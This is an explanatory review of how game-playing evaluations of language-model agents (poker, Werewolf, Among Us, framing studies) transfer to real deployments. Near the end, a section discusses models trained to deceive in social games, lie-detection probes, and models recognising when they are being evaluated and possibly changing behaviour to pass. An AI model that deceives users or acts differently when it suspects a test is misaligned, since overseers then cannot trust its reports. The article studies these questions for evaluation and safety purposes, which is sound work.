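| The Chameleon | who the chameleon is | probe |
| The Chameleon | the secret word | the model's own answer |

A cruder method explains the exception. The researchers could not fit an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they compared the activations with the model's internal representation of each possible word.

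A probe might do the reasoning itself instead of reading the result from the model. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the information in the prompt. It performed nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's probabilities, which can almost be found by counting past actions. For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, it did little better than chance, so the model must have done some of the reasoning.

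The comparison with the model's own answers is still uneven. The probe learns from many games labeled with the answers, while the model gets no such examples. In poker, the probe can learn how these particular opponents bet with high and low cards, information the model wasn't given. The result shows that the activations contain useful information missing from the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the model "knows" the answer in any ordinary sense, and the paper defines a belief as what a probe can decode.

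The decoded beliefs also tracked new evidence less accurately as play went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time. Seeing A once should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. Llama's decoded beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds but too little later, which a test with only a few rounds would miss. The correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action game and by the third turn in the other two games.

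#### What steering changed

For steering, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards representing a different opponent strategy, a higher opposing card or another secret word. They then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it showed when the new fact was true. A push with no useful effect would pass this check about half the time by chance.

In the two-action game, steering succeeded in around 70% of 300 trials. In poker, it succeeded about 50% of the time for gpt-oss, no better than chance. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, but there the researchers had only the cruder direction for secret words.

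A weak steering effect is hard to interpret. The model may hold a good estimate and fail to use it, or the probe may have found a direction that is only correlated with the estimate the model uses. The poker comparison is also complicated because an opponent with a higher card bets differently. The target situation therefore differs in its betting history as well as in the hidden card, but steering changes only the activations and leaves the old bets in the prompt.

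#### Whether the beliefs would have helped

The strongest evidence does not depend on steering. In 1,000 two-action games, the researchers calculated what the model would have earned if it had played the best response to its decoded belief. For example, one payoff table in the paper gives these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Player chooses B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

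If the agent believes its opponent plays A 70% of the time, the expected score is 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.3 points for choosing A and 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.2 for choosing B, so B is the best response.

Playing this way would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play covered only 34% of the distance between random and perfect play. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have beaten their actual play, so poor reporting of beliefs was not the only problem.

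This fits Kingston and colleagues' finding that actions matched the correct posterior no better than they matched the stated belief. A model can contain better information than it reports and still not use it.

The researchers also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' actions a great deal but did not consistently raise their payoffs. It did reduce their preference for the action labelled A, so they chose B more often when B was the best response. Written beliefs therefore influenced the models' actions more than internal ones did, which is another reason not to treat a response to a written opponent profile as evidence of an inner belief.

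In the two-action game and poker, the researchers told the models to reply with only their action, so the models could not work out the expected values in their answers. Stronger models may also do better. With GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers could test only through its answers, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned when they added a third.

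## How far a result from a game carries

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to bargain with its suppliers but has only poker results to judge it by. In those results, the agent wins steadily, bluffs often, and sometimes acts against its own stated beliefs about the opponent's cards. The company could draw at least four conclusions, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| What might carry over | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
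|---|---|---|
| a skill | agents that win at poker bargain well | scores for the same agents on both tasks, with general ability held fixed |
| a characteristic error | an agent that ignores its beliefs in poker also ignores them when bargaining | the same error, measured in both tasks |
| a disposition | an agent that bluffs at poker will mislead suppliers | similar choices when the story, the stakes and the rules change |
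| the measuring method | evaluators can check beliefs and actions in bargaining as they do in poker | a trustworthy reference for the new task |

There is also less evidence for claims that extend further from the original game. Researchers have often tested what happens when only the wording changes, but they have rarely tested directly whether results from games carry over to real work.

### The same payoffs in another story

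Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four two-player games, each presented in five different stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In Snowdrift, also known as Chicken, both players do worst if both defect. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is best only if the other player cooperates too, and in the Prisoner's Delight it is always best.

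In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the cooperation rates for two of the stories off the published charts. One is a business meeting between chief executives, and the other is a conversation between friends who want a compromise. Each rate comes from 300 runs.

| Game | GPT-3.5, business → friends | GPT-4, business → friends | LLaMa-2, business → friends |
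|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

An evaluator would have called GPT-4 ruthless in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they had used only the business story, and generous if they had used only the other story.

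The researchers measure stability with the score

R = 1 − D(p, q) / ln 2

where p and q are the model's action probabilities in the two stories, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions with no overlap. From the rates in the table, GPT-4 scores about 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and GPT-3.5 about 0.94. But GPT-3.5 also scores 0.95 in the Prisoner's Delight, where it usually defected even though cooperating always pays more. Like OLMo in Kuhn poker, it is stable without playing well.

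Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also shrink every effect by 30%, which lowers the average rise in cooperation from 44 percentage points to 31. They mean this as a stress test, but the 30% isn't an estimate of how wrong a chart reading might be, so the original rates are more useful.

A model that changes its answer when the story changes is not always making a mistake. In the Stag Hunt, a friendly story is a sensible reason to expect the other player to cooperate, and cooperating is then the best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so expecting cooperation doesn't justify cooperating. Cooperating can still make sense if the model takes "friends" to mean that it should also care about the other player's payoff, because its goal is then more than its own printed payoff.

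These are old models, but newer ones also respond to the story. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their development while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both players cooperated 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action, which is to defect, about 91% of the time.

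That comparison changes both the story and the form of the outcomes, which the stories describe in words and the bare versions give as numbers. The researchers also tested the full stories with the numbers added. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding the numbers lowered the share of socially best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and three other models, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for framing by adjusting every model's result by the same amount.

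The size of the payoffs can matter too. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling the payoffs, which leaves the incentives unchanged, moved cooperation by as much as 64 percentage points, and in opposite directions for different models. Kingston and colleagues found a much smaller shift in Kuhn poker, of 12 points or less.

Other studies found steadier behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) took a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and retold it as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated, and o1-mini still contributed far less, although its average rose moderately. The researchers ran the new story only once and the original five times, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

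Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) also report in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that their models' habits persisted under robustness checks. One habit was poor coordination in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Cobben and colleagues found that newer models matched in only 47% of such games, but this is weaker evidence of the same error because their players met only once and could not communicate. If a match is worth 2 to the player who prefers that option and 1 to the other, players who follow the symmetric equilibrium match 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44% of the time. In the repeated game, players can take turns, so failing to coordinate is a clearer fault.

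Most of these games reward cooperation, so a friendly story can affect how an agent plays them. Poker doesn't reward cooperation, so its results may depend less on the story. An evaluator can check this by presenting the same gamble in another setting. In the first river hand, calling offers a 40% chance of winning 150 and a 60% chance of losing 50. A firm deciding whether to contest a patent might face the same odds and amounts, in thousands of dollars. If an agent calls in the card game but chooses not to contest the patent, its poker results are a poor guide to how it handles risk.

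### New instances under the same rules

Changing only the story around a game leaves the best action unchanged. A new instance of the game keeps the rules but can change the best action, so it tests whether an agent has learned a rule or only remembers a move that worked.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The rules are often deliberately odd, such as in an office game where employees get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch rather than for working hard. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts. The researchers also ran these games with the same instance repeated, and compared how quickly the agents' scores rose over ten attempts between the two versions.

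| Agent | Points gained per attempt, same instance | Points gained per attempt, changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

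Seven of the nine agents learned more slowly when the instances changed. Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest when the same instance repeated but ranked eighth when the instances changed. The protocol specifies only three trials per game, so small differences, such as the gains for Qwen and Codex, may be noise.

One possible reason, judging from the logs, is that some agents remembered what had worked without figuring out why. For example, they kept choosing the same position on a menu after the items had changed. In the office game, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

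The harness also affects the result. GPT-5.6-SOL's learning rate fell by more than half in OpenCode, a general coding harness, but did not fall in Codex, which OpenAI built for its models. But a learning rate can also be low because an agent starts well and has less to gain, and Codex had the higher average score in the full set of games.

In a game about running a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but didn't use them to plan ahead when it assigned rooms, which left a later guest with nowhere safe to sleep. Researchers have found a similar fault in Kuhn poker, where some models' actions did not follow from their beliefs. In its next attempt at the inn game, Claude kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest safe options, so the failure was not a fixed limitation.

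### From one game to another

In Game Arena, a model's rank in one game does little to predict its rank in another. The table shows the nine models that have both a published chess rating and a poker result.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker rank (of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 6 |
| o3 | 1009 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 3 |
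| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.12. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength is "not consistent across games". Part of the difference may come from the harness, because the chess prompt does not list the legal moves.

Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and did badly in poker, but it was also in the top tier in Werewolf, where every player's role is secret, and it did well both as a werewolf and on the villagers' side. Its poker results therefore don't show that it cannot handle hidden information. Its fault seems to be narrower, in that it played too cautiously for a game with only two players. It entered 55% of its hands, fewer than any other model, and when an opponent raised its big blind it folded 44% of the time, more than any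 other model.

Werewolf results also vary by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lowered their team's chances when they played the Seer, a villager who secretly learns other players' identities and has to persuade the village without becoming the werewolves' next victim. Results from the Seer role would be more useful than the overall ranking for studying how an agent shares confidential information.

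*GENSTRAT*, which first appeared in May 2026, was motivated by the concern that performance on standard games "may not cleanly transfer" to a deployer's own setting. Its findings are more encouraging. The researchers ranked 12 models on 50 generated betting games, in more than 40,000 matches, and checked whether the ranking predicted results in other new games.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
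|---|---|
| ten more betting games | 0.96 |
| ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation, taken one at a time | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| the same six games pooled | 0.95 |

The researchers also checked whether general ability explained the result. They controlled for each model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers, and the pooled correlation was still 0.90. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

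The two studies differ in ways that probably account for much of the disagreement. All the games in *GENSTRAT*, including the market and the negotiation, run on the same engine, come with a written rulebook and list the legal actions. Its models also range from GPT-6 Astra to Llama 3.3 70B, which lost about three chips per game relative to the leaders. Models that far apart will finish in the same order in most games. Differences specific to one model in one game were about a third as large as the differences in overall strength, but about two-thirds as large without Llama. An overall ranking is therefore much less reliable for choosing between two strong models than between a strong model and a weak one.

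Transfer between two games can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) found that training a model on a single-text game helped it in another game, "Dex Texts", more than training on "Dex Texts" helped in the single-text game.

### From older models to newer ones

A fault found in one model may be absent from the next. The three small models that Kingston and colleagues tested often had higher regret than random play. *GENSTRAT* computed exact equilibria for 27 of its 50 games and had ten models play against them. The five strongest models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to 0.28), while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. The games in which models differ most were too large to solve, so these figures mostly describe the easier games.

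The strongest models still have another fault, which earlier models also showed in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. They almost always choose the same action in situations where equilibrium play mixes several. This has little effect in these small games. If the model's other moves were held at equilibrium, an opponent who exploited the habit would gain about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest.

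### From games to other benchmarks

If game scores reflect useful abilities, they should correlate with scores on other tests. Zhang and colleagues compared eight models' scores in four games other than poker (Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush) with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. Scores in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to their targets, correlated strongly with scores in mathematics and coding. Tetris and 2048 scores correlated with scores on pattern recognition tests, and Candy Crush scores with coding scores.

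An alternative explanation is that better models do better at everything. If Sokoban and mathematics scores each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and share nothing else, they will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. The researchers report no control for general ability.

The choice of models makes the problem worse. Three of the eight (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) are not reasoning models, and all three scored zero in Sokoban even with the full harness. The five reasoning models all scored above zero. A benchmark that ranked those five above the other three, but ordered the models within each group at random, would still have a rank correlation with Sokoban of about 0.74 on average, roughly the level needed for statistical significance with eight models. A strong correlation may therefore show only that reasoning models do better on both tests. With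 four games and 20 benchmarks, there are also 80 correlations, of which about four would pass the usual threshold by chance.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a fuller version of this work, also predicts the game rankings from five kinds of ability: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings is 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. A formula with five weights and an offset can fit eight models closely whether or not the abilities matter, so the Sokoban result is weak evidence that they do.

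Training experiments are better evidence because they change one thing and measure the effect. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a simplified version of Sokoban and tested it on other tasks.

| Task | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks), text version | 64.7 | 64.1 |
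| Blocksworld, 1D version | 17.9 | 32.7 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 |
| WebShop (finding a product in a simulated online shop) | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (writing database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Some skill clearly carried over, even to the simulated shop WebShop, but it may not have been planning. Blocksworld scores rose a great deal in the 1D and 2D versions but not at all in the text version, so the model may mainly have become better at reading layouts. The WebShop gain could come from practice at acting over several turns, since the model started from a very low score. Mathematics scores did not improve, although the correlations had linked mathematics with Sokoban, and the database score fell.

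### From games to open-ended work

A supplier negotiation, a trading account or an office job lacks most of the features that make a game easy to score.

| In a card game | In open-ended work | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| the rules are complete and fixed | some rules are unwritten, and they can change | certainty about what an action leads to |
| the prompt can list every legal action | the agent has to think of the options | a fixed set of actions to compare |
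| one side's gain is the other's loss | both sides can gain, or both can lose | equilibrium play as a safe standard |
| software computes the odds | experts may disagree even afterwards | the posterior and the regret |
| the evaluator can deal the hand again | the situation happens once | averages and exact replays |

Any one of these changes can alter behaviour unpredictably. Players in heads-up poker, for example, have nothing to agree on, while people at work make promises and sign contracts. When Cobben and colleagues let players exchange messages before a game of Chicken, the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 26%, and with binding contracts it rose to 38%. Models that were told the other player would swerve often went straight.

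To test directly whether results from a game carry over to real work, researchers would need to measure the same agents in both and check whether their skills or errors match. None of the studies described here does that. *GENSTRAT* comes closest with its market and negotiation, but these are still games with fixed rules, and the paper leaves agentic settings to future work. It also mentions experiments in which models have run a small shop or traded in a marketplace, but those can't show whether poker results carry over unless the same models also play poker.

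The mismatches between models' explanations and their trades in Alpha Arena resemble those in poker logs, which hints that findings from poker may carry over to trading. But nobody measured the mismatches in the two settings in the same way, so they could have different causes. Wang and colleagues also report that models that did well on standard reasoning tests traded erratically in Alpha Arena.

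The method of measurement may apply more widely than any finding about a particular model. Suppose an agent can make one offer for a machine that is worth $100 to the person it is buying for. The seller's lowest acceptable price is either $60 or $90. If the chance of the lower limit is 40%, offering $60 earns 0.4 × 40 = $16 on average and offering $90 earns a certain $10. If the seller's earlier messages reduce that chance to 20%, offering $60 earns only $8 on average, and $90 is the better offer. A researcher who programs the seller knows how its messages depend on its limit, and can compute the posterior, the best offer and the regret just as in poker. This task is also much closer to the agent's real job than poker is. If the agent ignores its own beliefs about the seller here, that directly supports the claim that this error carries over.

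### Professionals in laboratory games

Economists have also tested the opposite direction, asking whether human professionals' skill in the field carries over to the laboratory. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional footballers play a two-action game with the same structure as a penalty kick, which rewards unpredictable play. Unlike the students, the professionals played close to the equilibrium. They also did well in an unfamiliar card game with four actions.

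Levitt, List and Reiley got a different result in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010). They tested world-class poker players, bridge professionals, American professional footballers and students, and none of the four groups generally played close to the equilibrium. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the professionals could not transfer their skill at randomising from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one. In the same year, John Wooders reanalysed the data from the 2008 study and found that the footballers in it departed from equilibrium in several ways. For example, they tended to overuse an action in one half of the experiment and underuse it in the other.

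The case for transfer is therefore weak, even for people who had practised a closely related skill for years. This also makes a bad result in an abstract game ambiguous. A poker champion who mixes badly in a laboratory game can still mix well at the table, and an agent that fails at Kuhn poker might do better in a task that resembles its training. The evidence on framing gives little reason to assume that language models are less tied to particular settings than people are, although having read about thousands of settings may make them so.

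### Bluffing and lying

Bluffing is part of poker, and everyone at the table knows that a large bet can come from a weak hand. An agent that bluffs well can act on what the other players believe about its cards, but this doesn't show that it is willing to mislead a user, who has not agreed to rules that allow bluffing.

Werewolf comes closer to ordinary lying because players have to make false statements. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues present it as a safe place to study both deception and resistance to it. They instruct each model to put its team's victory above its own survival, and a werewolf that admits the truth is failing at the task. A high rating as a werewolf therefore measures the ability to deceive when the rules call for it.

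The same is true of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a spaceship's crew and kill them one by one. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a text version in *Among Us*. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. They also tested whether linear probes trained outside the game could detect lies in it. The probes were fitted to a model's activations on examples in which it was told to pretend to be dishonest. In the game, the probes scored a random deceptive statement higher than a random honest one more than 95% of the time.

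This is good evidence that a detector can carry over from one setting to another. But both settings gave the model a reason to lie, so the probes may be detecting that the model is playing a dishonest role, and might miss a model that deceives for its own reasons. Even a good detector is less useful when lies are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's statements to users are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of them while also flagging 10% of the honest ones. Of every 1,000 statements, it flags 9 lies and 99 honest statements, so only about one in 12 flagged statements is a lie.

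A better test of an agent's willingness to lie would question it after a match. The user could ask how many chips it lost, or whether it broke any instructions. Lying to the user is not part of poker, and the answers can be checked against the log.

Even then, the agent might be honest because it recognises that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. But Cobben and colleagues found few signs of recognition in their scenarios. They used a language model to check samples of ten models' reasoning for signs that the model being tested had noticed the test and changed its behaviour to pass. The average score was 0.34%, and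 no model scored above 2%.

The two results are compatible. A model can identify a test when asked but never mention it otherwise, and a judge that reads its reasoning can find only what the model writes down. In poker, the prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, so it hardly has to guess. It is less clear whether the model would make the same choices if it thought the money was real.

### What a game can refute

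Wang and colleagues accept that their poker environment leaves out much of the complexity of real applications, but say its purpose is to isolate how agents interact and update their beliefs, not to measure skill at a particular task. This is a good defence of the method because researchers can use a game to tell a wrong belief from a bad calculation, which they can rarely do in a real negotiation.

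Games are also well suited to refuting general claims, because one clear counterexample is enough. The claim that a model always gives impossible events zero probability is false if, in a single hand of Leduc poker, the model assigns any probability above zero to a card its opponent cannot hold. Gemini 3 Pro's results in chess and poker are enough to reject the claim that the strongest model at one strategic game will be strong at the others.

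The defence is weaker for positive claims. An agent that passes a test in one game may still fail elsewhere, and the studies of professionals suggest that an agent that fails the test may still do its usual work well. A fault in a game is best treated as a reason to check for the same fault in the real task.

### Checks before a claim about deployment

1. State what is supposed to carry over: a skill, an error, a disposition or the method. Decide in advance what result would count against the claim.
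2. Repeat the decisions in several stories and with larger and smaller payoffs. Include a version in the language of the real task.
3. Change the instance so that an action which worked before is now wrong.
4. Look for the same result in a second game with a different format, and compare models of similar general ability.
5. Test the exact model and harness that the company will use, with the same memory and tools, and test again after an update.
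6. Build a simulation of the real task in which the researcher sets the hidden facts, as in the example of the machine. Measure beliefs, actions and regret there too.
7. For claims about honesty, use situations in which lying breaks the user's instructions and the truth is on record. Make some of them hard to tell from real use.
8. Begin the real work with small stakes and human approval, log the decisions, and check whether the errors found in the game occur there.
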